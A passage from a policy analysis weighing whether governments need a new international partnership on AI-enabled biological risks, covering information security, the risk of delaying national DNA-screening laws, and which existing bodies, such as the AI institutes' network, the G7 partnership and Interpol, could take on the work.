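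A partnership could also leak the information it is meant to protect. An attacker could use a list of models that are good at dangerous tasks to decide which ones to seek out, and every new member would add people who could steal or misplace it. The best protection is to share less. An alert can include a rating and a contact without describing the method, and each institute can keep its test questions private. Mengesha suggests giving many people access to the scenarios for planning, but restricting who sees each organisation's response. The members could test this approach with harmless mock alerts. If officials needed to know how to make the pathogen before they could act on an alert, the system would be too dangerous to expand.

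The most serious objection is probably that a partnership could delay national laws. A minister who does not want to regulate DNA suppliers could promise to wait for the partnership's recommendations, and a parliament might accept that for years. Negotiations would also take officials away from work on national laws that are nearly ready. NTI and its partner want screening to fit domestic law, and the London signatories want to build on existing national rules, so neither group intends its proposal to replace national regulation.

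A condition of membership could prevent this. Each government would have to introduce a screening bill by a fixed date or lose its vote. That might speed up national law, since ministers dislike being the only member to miss a deadline. Without the condition, the partnership would give governments an easy excuse for delay. The condition would also show how much governments want the partnership, because signing a declaration would not be enough to join.

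American politics makes a strong new body unlikely for now. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His opposition probably rules out an organisation with power over American developers, but not necessarily a small arrangement for exchanging warnings, which would not regulate anyone. Other governments could also start without the United States, but the partnership would then lack the country where most of the largest AI companies are based.

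### Could an existing body do the work?

Adding biology to an existing body's mandate would usually be faster and cheaper than creating a new body, because the existing one already has members, offices and staff. But most of the bodies that could take on the work are suited to only one part of it and would do the rest badly.

| Existing body | What it could take on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
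| AI institutes' network | Joint tests of models | No China, and no record of joint biological exercises |
| G7-led Global Partnership | Money for screening and training | No China or Russia, and little AI expertise |
| Global Health Security Agenda | Reviews and training in many countries | No power to enforce and no model testers |
| OECD's AI partnership | Common definitions and advice on access | Poorly suited to secret information |
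| Interpol | Warnings about suspects | Members include governments that may misuse them |

Interpol, the international police organisation, deserves more attention in this debate. It connects the police of 196 countries, including the United States and China, and has a unit for preventing bioterrorism. The London signatories would welcome its help with cyberattacks, but do not mention it in their section on biology. Interpol's members include authoritarian governments, and some have used its notices to pursue critics. It could handle cases in which police already suspect a crime, but a company's doubts about a scientist should go through a smaller group first.

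The AI institutes' network could start work on biology soonest. Two members could test the same model on harmless laboratory tasks and share only the scores. Others could join once they had staff who could interpret the results. The network would need advice from biologists, which Britain's new biosecurity lab or a university could provide. It would also need an agreement with each developer before sharing anything confidential. It would miss many specialised biological models unless the members invited the university groups that build them.

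If the work is split among these bodies, nobody would be responsible for a warning that was not clearly assigned to either the network or Interpol, and each could think the other was dealing with it. A coordinator with a small staff and a list of contacts might solve the problem, but would need authority from governments to demand an answer. An expanded mandate that included such a coordinator would differ from a small new partnership mostly in name.

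Governments could find out in about a year whether they need a new partnership. They could ask the AI institutes to run one biological test together, the G7 partnership to pay for screening at a group of small suppliers, and all the bodies involved to practise passing on a mock warning. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so it will chair the G7 partnership, which has the most money to offer. Outsiders should take a short plan for the exercise to the other G7 countries' foreign ministries before 2027, because the United States will find it harder to drop a proposal that three or four governments already support.
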